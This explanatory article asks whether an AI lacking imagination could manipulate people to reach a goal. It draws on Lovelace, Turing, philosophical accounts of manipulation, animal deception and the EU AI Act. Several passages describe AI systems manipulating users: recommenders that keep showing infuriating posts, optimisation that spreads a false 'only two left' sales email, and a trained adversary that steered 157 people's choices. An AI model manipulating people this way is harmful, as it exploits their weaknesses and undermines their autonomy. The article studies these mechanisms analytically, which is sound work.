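# Whether an AI system without imagination could manipulate people to reach a goal

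## What does the objection from imagination say, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write advertisements, advise customers and hold long private conversations, and people disagree about whether these systems could manipulate their users. One argument that they could not is that scheming takes imagination, which machines lack. Akli Adjaoute, the founder of Brighterion, a company that made fraud-detection software, gave the general form of this argument in *No, AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with the trade publication InformationWeek (Bertolucci, 2015). He argued that fear of malevolent thinking machines is unfounded because computers lack the imagination that people have.

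He gave the example of asking someone in a tenth-floor office to run with a full bucket of water to the reception desk on the first floor. The person objects before taking a step, because they foresee that running will make the water splash. On his account, a computer cannot foresee this and merely carries out instructions very fast.

The person with the bucket foresees a result, but elsewhere in the interview Adjaoute was talking about awareness. He remarked that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, "doesn't even know it's playing chess", and he asked how a program that works through zeros and ones could be aware of what it is doing. Yet Deep Blue chose its moves by calculating which positions would follow from each, so it foresaw results too. It therefore had some imagination, within a very narrow field, if the word means foresight. If the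 word means awareness, the person with the bucket is a poor example of it.

Adjaoute was speaking of AI danger in general, and the claim that a machine without imagination could not manipulate people is a narrower reconstruction of his. A piece in the review Inference comes closest to the narrower claim. It discusses elaborate deceptions such as Operation Mincemeat, in which the British used a corpse to pass false invasion plans to the enemy in 1943. Planting misleading papers was an old trick, but this one required somebody to originate plot twists, characters and a good deal of convincing prose, and the piece argues that computers originate nothing. It then raises the question of what a future AI could do.

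The opposite view also has public champions. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the writer Yuval Noah Harari cited evolution as evidence that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quoted him to disagree, and compared such accounts to ghost stories around a campfire. Harari's claim applies to an AI system only if the system can want to survive, which a sceptic about machine minds will not grant.

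### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The phrase about originating nothing goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* finds two claims in that sentence. The first is that the machine can do everything we know how to instruct it to do, and the second, which the objection from imagination depends on, is that it can do only that.

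Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that proposed the imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written replies. He agreed with Douglas Hartree, an early writer on computing, that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could learn, and that this left open whether somebody could build one. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. Given enough storage and speed, a suitable program would make it mimic any other digital machine, so if any of them can originate something, the Engine could too.

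Turing answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by arguing that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they surprised him constantly. He thought philosophers tend to assume that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

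Turing did not expect this reply to silence his critic, who could say that the surprise comes from a creative act by the observer and reflects no credit on the machine. The reply is a weak defence of machine creativity. It works better against Lovelace's "only", because a person can give an order without knowing what carrying it out will involve. For example, we know how to give the instruction "find the wording that sells most" even when we have no idea which wording that is.

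Her objection still has defenders. Mind Matters (2022), a website that argues against machine minds, dismissed Turing tests as proving only that clever programmers can trick gullible people. It described one chatbot's abrupt changes of topic as rambling, not creativity. The website may be right about creativity, but it concedes that people were fooled. The remaining dispute is whether the program or the programmer is to blame.

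### The argument in two premises

Set out in full, the narrower argument runs:

1. Whatever manipulates people has imagination.
2. No machine has imagination.
3. Therefore no machine manipulates people.

The argument has a valid form: if every M is an I, and no C is an I, then no C is an M. But "I" must stand for the same property in both premises. Suppose premise 1 is true of one ability, I₁, and premise 2 is true of another, I₂. Then the premises don't rule out a machine that has I₁, lacks I₂, and manipulates people. Logicians call this fault equivocation. Someone commits it if they defend premise 1 with the bucket (schemers must foresee results) and premise 2 with the remark about Deep Blue (computers are not aware of anything).

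Adding the premise that nothing can have I₁ without I₂ (for example, that foresight is impossible without awareness) would repair the argument. But this is a substantial claim about minds and needs its own evidence. The argument also depends on the claim that manipulation requires imagination. The fact that human manipulators use imagination shows at most that this is how humans manipulate people. And as Hartree saw, a survey of existing machines does not settle what all machines must lack.

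Some people reject premise 1 outright. Heather Roff argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that AI agents with no grasp of other minds can still learn to deceive. Mind Matters' *Machines Never Lie but Programmers… Sometimes* (2020) quoted her and objected that software that goes wrong has a bug, and that "deceptive" is just a grander name for it. That objection is about what to call the event, and the person dealing with the software may hold a false belief under either name.

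### Four meanings of "imagination"

Philosophers give little reason to expect a single definition of imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) first defines imagining broadly, as representing something without aiming to capture how things actually and presently are. But it calls it doubtful that any one component of the mind does everything people credit to imagination. Kendall Walton, author of the best-known modern book on the subject, asked what all imaginings have in common and admitted that he could not say. Bence Nanay would drop the word from the science of the mind.

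Attempts to divide imagination into kinds are more useful here. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, separate sensory imagination, creative imagination, and a "recreative" kind that lets people take up perspectives other than their own. Kind (2017), in *Imagination*, adds that philosophers have invoked imagination to explain how we reason about what would have happened if things had gone differently. A swindler may use all four abilities in one scam. For example, he may plan to phone an elderly woman, pose as a lawyer, and tell her that her grandson has caused a car accident and will spend the night in a cell unless she sends bail money at once.

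Imagery is having pictures, sounds or feelings in the mind without perceiving them. The swindler, for example, hears in advance the grave voice he will put on and sees the woman standing by her telephone. Aristotle, Descartes and Hume all thought that imagination had to involve images, but most philosophers now accept that people can imagine without them. Neil Van Leeuwen gives the example of a Tolkien reader who imagines that elves can live forever. No mental picture could show this, because picturing an endless life would take too long. Some people report that they cannot form mental images at all, a condition known as aphantasia, though researchers dispute whether they lack imagery or have only weak or unconscious images.

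Counterfactual simulation is working out what would happen if one did something, before doing it. The swindler expects the woman to call her daughter if she hangs up, so he plans to keep her on the line. This is the ability in the bucket story. Philosophers discuss much of it as supposition, as when someone supposes that a candidate wins the election and reasons through what follows for the economy. They disagree about whether supposition is imagination. Currie and Ravenscroft say it is, while Magdalena Balcerak Jackson treats it as a separate act of accepting a proposition and reasoning from it. Amy Kind sets two conditions for imagination to teach us facts: the imagined scene must match the world as it is, and an imagined change must have the consequences that such a change would bring. Kind is writing mainly about mental images, but a calculation could meet both conditions.

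Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another person believes, wants or feels. The swindler uses it to judge that the woman loves her grandson, does not know where he is tonight, and trusts lawyers. According to the theory theory, people do this by applying a tacit theory of how minds work, and imagination has no special part in it. According to the rival simulation theory, they recreate the other person's state of mind in their own, though in some recent versions this can happen entirely outside consciousness. The choice matters to the objection because, of the two, only a strong simulation theory would link understanding a victim to having something like an inner life.

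Premise 1 looks strongest in this third sense. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI programs that produce text, follows a 1983 study by Wimmer and a colleague in arguing that deception is a sign of theory of mind, because the deceiver's plan includes the victim's false belief as a sub-goal. To cause a false belief intentionally, a deceiver must understand that others can have false beliefs. The argument is persuasive about intentional deceit, but it does not apply to influence that misleads people without anyone or anything planning their error, or to influence that involves no false belief, such as nagging.

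Inventiveness is producing ideas that are new and not copied from examples. It differs from imagery, since picturing one's own kitchen takes no originality. Kant held that imagination makes a process creative, while most philosophers today think it often helps but is not strictly necessary. Lovelace's remark and the argument about Operation Mincemeat both concern inventiveness. The swindler needs it if he devises a story that nobody has told before. But the false emergency is a stock trick, and he can collect the money by reading it from somebody else's script, without having any new ideas.

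Writers on AI already distinguish these senses, sometimes within a single paper. For example, *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that text-producing AI programs have any mental states, and calls the programs' claims to have them false and dangerous. Yet it urges designers to build in "something like a real Theory of Mind", meaning a component that predicts what the user will think of a reply. Whether current systems already have any of the four abilities is a question of fact that a denial of consciousness does not answer.

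### Manipulation and persuasion

Most experiments define persuasion broadly, as any change in belief or behaviour caused by communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. Manipulation is narrower and harder to define. Philosophers place it between rational persuasion, which offers good reasons, and coercion, which leaves no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts the main accounts of manipulation into three families.

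On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing a choice, as when a surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate but not the 10% death rate. It does not fit guilt trips or nagging well, because their victims usually notice them.

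Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short, for example by causing a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. This account explains why Iago counts as a manipulator, since he gives Othello false beliefs and makes him jealous without cause. It is harder to apply to peer pressure, which may involve no error.

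Pressure is the remaining candidate. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug because resisting would be awkward. Most who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

The telephone swindle is manipulation on all these accounts, since the caller hides his purpose, plants a false belief and leaves no time to think. Harder cases have led philosophers to combine the accounts. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of its target. Noggle has more recently suggested that all manipulation induces mistakes, including choices people make against their own better judgement when pressure wears them down. Shlomo Cohen denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions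 can define manipulation, and holds that in the clearest cases the manipulator operates a person like a mechanism.

On a working definition close to Rudinow's, manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses, ignorance or emotions instead of giving them good reasons. This definition covers how the influence works, not the influencer's state of mind. Many philosophers' definitions include an intention, but whether they should is disputed, since an algorithm may manipulate viewers in a way its engineer never meant. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes such a case.

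### What it takes to pursue an objective

The objection concerns machines that manipulate people in order to reach a goal, and "in order to" can have a stronger or weaker meaning. Knowing how engineers give a machine an objective helps show how strong that meaning is here.

Optimisation is any process that changes a system step by step so that it scores higher on some measure. Reinforcement learning is a form of optimisation in which the system tries actions, and training makes those that precede a high score more likely. The score, called the reward, is a number that the designers define. It might be based on a sale, a thumbs-up from a user, or a shift in somebody's stated opinion. In the usual notation, θ stands for the system's adjustable numbers and R for the reward, and training adjusts θ to make the expected reward, E[R], as large as possible.

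Suppose a library's program sends reminders in two wordings, at first using each half the time, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the book comes back within a week. Wording A succeeds 40 times in 100 and wording B 55 times, so training shifts the program towards B. Training can do this without any record of why B works, or that readers exist. Turing described the principle in 1950, when he sketched a "child machine" that a teacher could educate by signals of reward and punishment. He noted that his definitions of those signals "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine".

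A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. An optimisation procedure alters the numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. The trained model writes replies by adding one fragment at a time. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's ratings or automatic checks of its answers.

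In the weakest sense, a system pursues an objective when reward has shaped it to act in ways that serve that objective. The library program does so in this sense. In a somewhat richer sense, a system pursues an objective when it behaves as if it intended to reach it. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) assumes that such models have no mental states such as intentions, so it uses the term "functional deception" to mean that a model puts out signals as if it had intentions that lead to deceptive behaviour. Biologists do the same when they describe animal behaviour in psychological terms without making claims about what the animals think.

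Choosing means to an end is even more demanding. The system must represent the outcome in some way, predict what each available action would lead to, and take the one that leads to that outcome. Deep Blue did this with chess positions. Intention in the everyday sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as planning or deciding to bring something about, is the most demanding, and many people would add that the planner must be aware of the plan.

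Whether premise 1 is trivial depends on what "pursuing" a goal means. If it means choosing actions by their predicted results, it already requires counterfactual simulation, which is one sense of imagination. A machine that manipulates people to reach a goal would then have imagination in that sense by definition, and the premise would be true but trivial. If being shaped by reward is enough to count as pursuing a goal, the premise is a claim about the world. It would be false if a process like the library's, rewarded with money or votes instead of returned books, ever settled on a wording that works by frightening people.

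## Must a manipulator intend or imagine the effect?

Definitions that treat manipulation as a kind of trying give the best support for Premise 1, the claim that whatever manipulates people has imagination. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Robert Noggle's 1996 trickery account as the most influential. On that account, a manipulator tries to induce faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) likewise describes Noggle's manipulator as someone who intentionally influences another person's attitudes.

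An attempt differs from an accident because it can succeed or fail. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, and we can say he succeeded because suspicion was his aim. Something in Iago must have represented Othello's suspicion before Othello felt it. The early version of Noggle's account also requires, with good reason, that the manipulator regard the resulting belief or emotion as faulty. A woman who recommends a useless remedy that she trusts gives her friend a false belief, but few people would call her a manipulator.

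A manipulator of this kind has to represent what the target thinks now, what the target would think after the trick, and why the new state would be a mistake. This requires theory of mind and counterfactual simulation. It does not require imagery, because the manipulator could calculate the effect without picturing it, or inventiveness, because it could reuse an old trick. So premise 1 holds for only two of the four senses of "imagination", even under the definition most favorable to it.

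### Accounts that ask for less

Several philosophers think this requirement is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get their way, even if they are unaware of that aim, and are reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to. Similarly, young children can behave manipulatively before they can form complicated intentions.

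These examples are evidence that manipulation doesn't require awareness. They are weaker evidence that someone can manipulate without representing anything, because Joan has a human mind and may be hiding a wish from herself.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk does not require a manipulator to intend to lead anyone astray. On his account, manipulators aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. In a case he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father, Mike, does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York. Mike keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He does not hide what he is doing, and he believes that Janice ought to feel guilty, so he is not trying to give her an emotion that he considers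 faulty. Klenk still counts him as a manipulator.

The account is broad enough to include parents who steer small children without explaining why, which Klenk accepts because he does not treat "manipulation" as a term of blame. It also still requires an aim, and a sceptic can deny that a machine has one. In a later paper, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), Klenk proposes instead that influence need only be non-accidental, and that a system's function can make it so. YouTube's recommender, the program that picks which videos to show, has the function of keeping people on the site. Saying that it "wants" them to stay is a metaphor, but one based on what the system optimises for.

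Klenk also came to regret the word "careless", which suggested that manipulators are lazy, and in *Rethinking Manipulation* prefers "indifference", since a manipulator may choose the means with great care. A machine is easily counted as indifferent to people's reasons if nobody built it to track them. This may be too easy, because one could reply that only something capable of caring about reasons can be indifferent to them.

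Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson also defend an account without intentions, in *Manipulative Machines*. They start from the idea that manipulation influences desires in a way that bypasses rational decision-making. In their own counterexample to this idea, published by Cardiff University, another person's behaviour floods a man called Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. That person has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but has not manipulated him. One way to exclude such cases is to ask why the influence exists. The person did not act that way because it would make Daniel want a drink, whereas a platform may keep sending a certain notification because it brings people back.

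The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases or votes for a candidate. Some would say that the algorithm manipulates people, because manipulation doesn't require intention. Others would say that it doesn't, because it has no intentions. Still others would call its influence "manipulation-like", or attribute the manipulation to a designer who took too little care. All of them can agree on what the algorithm does and how it affects its users.

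Researchers who run experiments often define manipulation without mentioning intention. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about warning people while a chatbot is influencing them, counts a system as manipulative if it secretly steers users' beliefs, feelings or decisions towards a goal they do not know about.

### A functional definition of intent

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out a problem with leaving intention out altogether. A program that is still trying actions at random might once do something covert and harmful that would increase its reward. Calling this manipulation seems too strict, because the program does not behave that way consistently. They therefore describe manipulation along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and discuss the difficulties of including each in a definition.

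A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward. Carroll and colleagues find such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through a person's state of mind. For example, a post shown today may affect a user's mood, which may affect how much the user clicks tomorrow. The incentive grows when the system adds up its rewards over a longer time, since some changes in people take many steps. But the system may never act on the incentive, perhaps because it had too little data to discover it.

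Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. Janice's case is a problem for this division, because she knows what her father is doing and dislikes it, yet she is free to go. Harm is even harder to define, since people disagree about which changes in belief are harmful. A program that orders maths exercises, for example, is useful because it changes what students believe.

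They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about the system's moral status. It is hard to tell when a system is planning. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it had alternatives, took the action, and expected it to be at least as good as any of them. If a is the action and U measures how good the outcome is, then E[U | a] ≥ E[U | a′] for every alternative a′, with expectations taken from the agent's own model of the world. Hal Ashton's definition, drawn from criminal law, requires that the system foresees the result, can observe it and benefits from it. Any system that meets either definition has a form of counterfactual simulation.

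Another approach looks only at behaviour. Zachary Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. Carroll and colleagues suggest using this idea to measure intent. Applied to a single effect, the idea is that a system intends the effect if it would act differently when the effect no longer followed. A tester can check this by cutting the link between the action and the effect, giving the system a chance to notice, and seeing whether it does something else.

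A thermostat fails this test because it reacts to the temperature but not to whether its action changes the temperature. Suppose it switches on the heating whenever the room falls below 20°C. If someone disconnected the boiler, it would keep signalling for heat. If someone connected the same switch to a cooler, it would keep cooling a cold room.

Whether a recommender passes the test depends on what counts as the system. A recommender might show people infuriating posts because such posts used to hold their attention, and people might then grow bored with them. If its engineers have frozen the program, it will keep showing the posts, as the thermostat keeps calling for heat. If they retrain it every night on the latest clicks, it will soon show something else. The program therefore passes only when its training is counted as part of the system.

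The test also has to be applied to a specific effect. If users kept clicking but no longer got angry, the retrained recommender would behave as before. So it aims at clicks, with anger only a means to them, and it could keep making people angry without having any representation of anger.

Within one conversation, and without retraining, a chatbot can adjust its behaviour to what would produce a particular effect. Suppose a charity's chatbot tells a donor a sad story, and the donor replies that only audited accounts will persuade her. If the chatbot drops the story and offers the accounts, it has adjusted to what would produce a donation. If it repeats the story to everybody whatever they reply, it may only be imitating its training text. Carroll and colleagues consider such imitation the simplest way for a language model to become manipulative.

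Passing the test does not prove that a system foresaw anything. The chatbot might have predicted the donor's reaction, or it might simply have been trained to offer accounts to anyone who mentions them. The two can look the same from outside. Functional intent therefore supports premise 1 only if we add foresight to it, as Ashton does.

### Deceptive signals in plants and animals

Some organisms clearly exploit others without foresight. Bee orchids and their relatives give off scents that closely match the sex attractants of particular female insects, and many look and feel somewhat like the females. A male tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen, and carries it to the next flower he tries to mate with. The orchid has no brain. Over many generations, plants with a more convincing scent left more offspring, which fully explains the match.

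Cuckoo chicks exploit the parental care of other birds. In experiments that Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble published in 1998, reed warblers fed a lone cuckoo-sized chick of another species less than they would feed a cuckoo. They brought it more food when the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo's begging beside the nest. The cuckoo's rapid call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. A newly hatched cuckoo has had no chance to study its hosts, and nothing suggests that it knows what they mistake it for.

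The orchid is not a manipulator on Noggle's account, because it attempts nothing. It is one, or close to one, on Klenk's functional account, because its scent exists due to its effect on males and gives them no reason to visit. As with the recommender, the functional test of intent gives a split result. A single orchid would not change its scent if the males stopped coming, but the population might over generations.

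The fork-tailed drongo, a bird, is a more difficult case. Drongos in the Kalahari follow other animals, such as meerkats and pied babblers, and give real alarm calls when a predator approaches. They also give false alarms when one of these animals has found something to eat, and take the food when the animal runs for cover. They get nearly a quarter of their food this way. Tom Flower and colleagues reported in 2014 that drongos copy the alarm calls of many other species and often switch to a different call when the last one has failed. When the researchers played recordings to babblers, the birds responded less to a call they had heard repeatedly, but stayed alarmed if the call changed.

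A drongo that switches calls passes the functional test, because it acts differently when the effect does not follow. It might switch because it understands that the babbler no longer believes the first call. Or it might have learned by association that a new call often works after an old one has failed, which requires no concept of belief. Flower and colleagues did not claim to have shown that drongos have a theory of mind, and their observations fit both explanations. A newly arrived babbler could help to separate them. A drongo that tracked beliefs might try the old call on the newcomer, which had not yet learned to distrust it, while a drongo following the learned rule would avoid the call that had just failed.

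The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs made manipulation part of their general theory of signals. They argued in 1978 that an animal signals in order to change another animal's behaviour to its own advantage, and that natural selection, not the animal's insight, shapes the signal. A male cricket, for example, sings, and a female walks to his burrow herself. But the female may gain from finding a mate, so their sense of "manipulation" is wider than the one at issue here and includes influence that exploits nobody.

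The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a narrower definition in his 2010 book *Signals*. He studied signalling games, simple mathematical models in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on that signal. Neither needs a mind, since evolution or trial-and-error learning can set the rules they follow. For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state other than the actual one. Skyrms calls it deception when the sender does this systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

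The drongo's alarm shows how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predator is near on 10% of occasions and the drongo always calls when it is. Suppose the drongo also calls falsely on a fraction f of the remaining occasions. Then the probability that a predator is near, given a call, is

P(predator | call) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f).

If f is 0.1, a call raises the probability of a predator from 10% to about 53%, and a babbler would be wise to run. When there is no predator, that rise is misinformation, and the babbler loses a meal. If f were 1, the drongo would call all the time, the probability would stay at 10%, and the babbler would learn nothing from the call. False alarms depend on true ones for their effect, and the formula shows this without a term for what the drongo thinks.

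Some organisms can therefore exploit other creatures without representing their minds, but this does not show that the same is possible with people. A wasp responds to a scent in a fairly fixed way, while a person can ask who is speaking and why, or discuss it with a friend. Each trick also had an enormous number of generations in which to evolve. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether mindless selection can exploit human choices in the same way.

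### What children's lies show

The best evidence that deception does need theory of mind comes from children. In 2015 Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues published an experiment with three-year-olds who did not yet lie. Each child hid a treat, and an adult asked where it was. The child could keep the treat by misleading the adult, but these children revealed where it was. The researchers then trained some of them in theory of mind, teaching them for example that a person can believe something false, and taught the others about physical concepts instead.

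After the training, the children who had learned about beliefs began to deceive the adult consistently, and still did so more than a month later. The other children lied significantly less. This suggests that learning about other minds is a cause of lying. Because the researchers varied the training, it is much better evidence for this than the finding that children who understand false beliefs also tend to lie more.

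Theory of mind can help cause lying without being necessary for it, however. The experiment shows that it helps three-year-olds to lie in a game where they have to work out for themselves that a false answer would win the treat. It does not show what would happen if a child had thousands of attempts and repeated whatever worked. Such a child might learn to point to the wrong cup without thinking about what the adult believes. The result also does not apply to nagging and sulking, which small children manage well before they can lie. The study describes how humans usually learn one kind of manipulation, and it leaves open whether a system that learns differently would need theory of mind to do the same.

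### How the law treats intent

Laws differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulating financial markets is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom does not require intention.

The European Union's AI Act takes a mixed approach to intent. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Another rule in the article covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It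 also refers to objective or effect, but omits the word "purposefully".

"Purposefully" seems to require intent, but "or the effect" seems to remove that requirement. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a comment on the draft law, interpreted "purposefully" functionally, using the same definition of intent as Carroll and colleagues. It stressed that a system can have intent without reasoning or planning as a human does. On that reading, "purposefully" excludes chance effects but covers a system that manipulates people systematically.

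According to the preamble of the adopted Act, the company supplying or using the system need not have intended the harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban can also apply to a system that has learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques earned it better feedback from people, even if nobody planned this. On this reading, nobody has to show that the system imagined anything. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the courts will ultimately decide what the ban covers. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes much everyday manipulation.

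### What remains of the premise

Premise 1 is largely true if "manipulate" has the meaning Noggle gave it in 1996. In this sense, a manipulator must represent the target's state of mind and the change it is trying to bring about. A machine with neither theory of mind nor foresight could not do this, so the objection would succeed if machines lacked both.

A definition of manipulation strict enough to exclude the machine would achieve little, because the machine could still have the same effect on people. Suppose a swindler writes a message that frightens pensioners into sending money, and a program that has tested thousands of messages arrives at the same words. The pensioners lose as much in either case. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, accepts the strict definition. He argues that "manipulation" is the wrong word for much of what algorithms do on social media, since one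 often cannot find a manipulative intention or attitude behind it. But he still thinks the influence raises a moral problem about people's autonomy. Those who prefer to keep the word can use Klenk's (2022) distinction, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, between acting manipulatively and being manipulated.

Intent still matters for assigning blame. We blame the swindler and not the program, though we may blame whoever ran the program. Intent in the functional sense also affects how hard the influence is to stop. Male wasps learn to avoid places where orchids have fooled them. An individual orchid can do nothing about this, but a drongo tries another call when one stops working.

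## How can trial and error find a manipulative strategy?

Orchids took a great many generations to evolve scents that attract wasps. A shop that tests its advertisements on customers can go through a similar process in weeks. The process needs variation (more than one message in use), feedback from people (such as a record of who bought something), and retention (sending the messages with better results more often). As with the library's reminders, none of this requires understanding the customers or why a message works.

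Suppose a shop emails people about a kettle. One message describes the kettle honestly, and 5% of its readers buy one. Another message adds, falsely, that there are "only two left", and 8% of its readers buy. At first only 1% of the emails carry the false message. After each round, a program sets each message's share of the next round in proportion to the sales it has just made. If p is the false message's share in one round, its share in the next is

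p′ = 0.08p / (0.08p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The odds of the false message are its share of the emails divided by the honest message's share. They start at 1/99 and each round multiplies them by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, so after n rounds they are 1.6ⁿ/99. The false message makes up about 10% of the emails after five rounds, 53% after ten and 99% after twenty.

The program would have done the same if there really had been two kettles left, or if the better message had been an honest one with a clearer photograph. So the process has no bias towards dishonesty, and a falsehood spreads only if it raises the count. The result is still manipulation under the working definition, because customers buy the kettle wrongly believing that it is about to sell out.

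The outcome also depends on whether the program counts sales before or after returns. Suppose half of the people who bought because of the false message find out it was false and return the kettle, while nobody returns one bought after the honest message. The false message then makes four lasting sales per hundred readers, against five for the honest one. If the program counted sales after returns, the odds of the false message would shrink by a fifth each round until it died out, but it still takes over if the program counts sales on the day of purchase.

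### What blind trial cannot find

The false message could spread only because it was already in use. If its share had started at zero, it would have stayed there, since 1.6 times zero is zero. Selection only chooses among existing messages, so new ones have to come from another source, such as an employee, random changes of wording or a language model. Random changes to an English sentence mostly produce nonsense and might never arrive at "only two left", so an imaginative copywriter would help. But whoever supplies the message need not intend to deceive anyone. An employee might reuse an old email from a day when only two kettles were left.

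A rare message can also disappear through bad luck. If the shop writes to 1,000 people in the first round, ten of them get the false message, and there is a 43% chance that none of the ten buys a kettle. The program would then drop the message, even though it sells better.

Telling the two messages apart reliably takes many more readers. Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard formula gives the number of readers needed for each message as

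n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03²,

which is about 1,050. A large retailer reaches that many people in minutes. A negotiator who will meet a particular opponent once, over a particular contract, has a single attempt. Blind trial cannot handle an encounter like that, because the first result arrives when the encounter is over. The most it can provide is a tactic that worked on other people.

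Strategies with many steps are harder to find than single messages. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to steer people's choices in a simple game. In each of 100 trials, a person picks one of two options and finds out whether it gives a small reward. The designer decides which trials will have a reward on each option and tries to make people prefer one of them. The designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so neither is better overall. Even with this limit, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them on people.

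### A program trained to steer human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) searched for strategies in this game by training a program, which they called an adversary, to place the rewards. The adversary could in principle have learned by playing against people, but they considered this unfeasible because people are slow and the training needs a very large number of games. They therefore trained it on a model of people and brought in real people only at the end.

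To build the model, they took the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. They fitted a recurrent neural network to these choices, which is a network that keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. After each trial it takes in the person's last choice and whether it paid, updates its summary, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. The fitting adjusts the network's numbers, Θ, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

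L(Θ) = −Σ log π(aₜ).

Here aₜ is the choice a person made on trial t, π(aₜ) is the probability the network gave that choice, and the sum runs over all trials and people. L gets smaller as the network gives higher probability to the choices people made.

A network of this kind can learn people's habits without being given a description of them. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) fitted one to the choices of people who pressed buttons to earn snacks. Healthy volunteers were less likely to repeat a choice right after it earned them a snack, and the network reproduced this. A standard formula for learning from rewards could not, because in that formula a reward always makes the choice that earned it more attractive.

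The researchers kept the model of the 484 people fixed while they trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the adversary each time the simulated player chose the target. They tested versions of the adversary after between 100,000 and 900,000 training steps and kept the best. Then they recruited 157 new people online, who earned a cent for every reward they found. These people chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% one might expect when both options carry the same number of rewards. They were somewhat harder to steer than the simulated players, who had chosen the target 76% of the time.

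In one simulated game, the adversary began by rewarding the target option several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other option's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose it. The player never saw those rewards, so they couldn't learn that the other option was just as good. The adversary then rewarded the target only now and then, which saved rewards for later and did little to weaken the player's preference. If the player strayed, the adversary brought them back with a short burst of rewards on the target.

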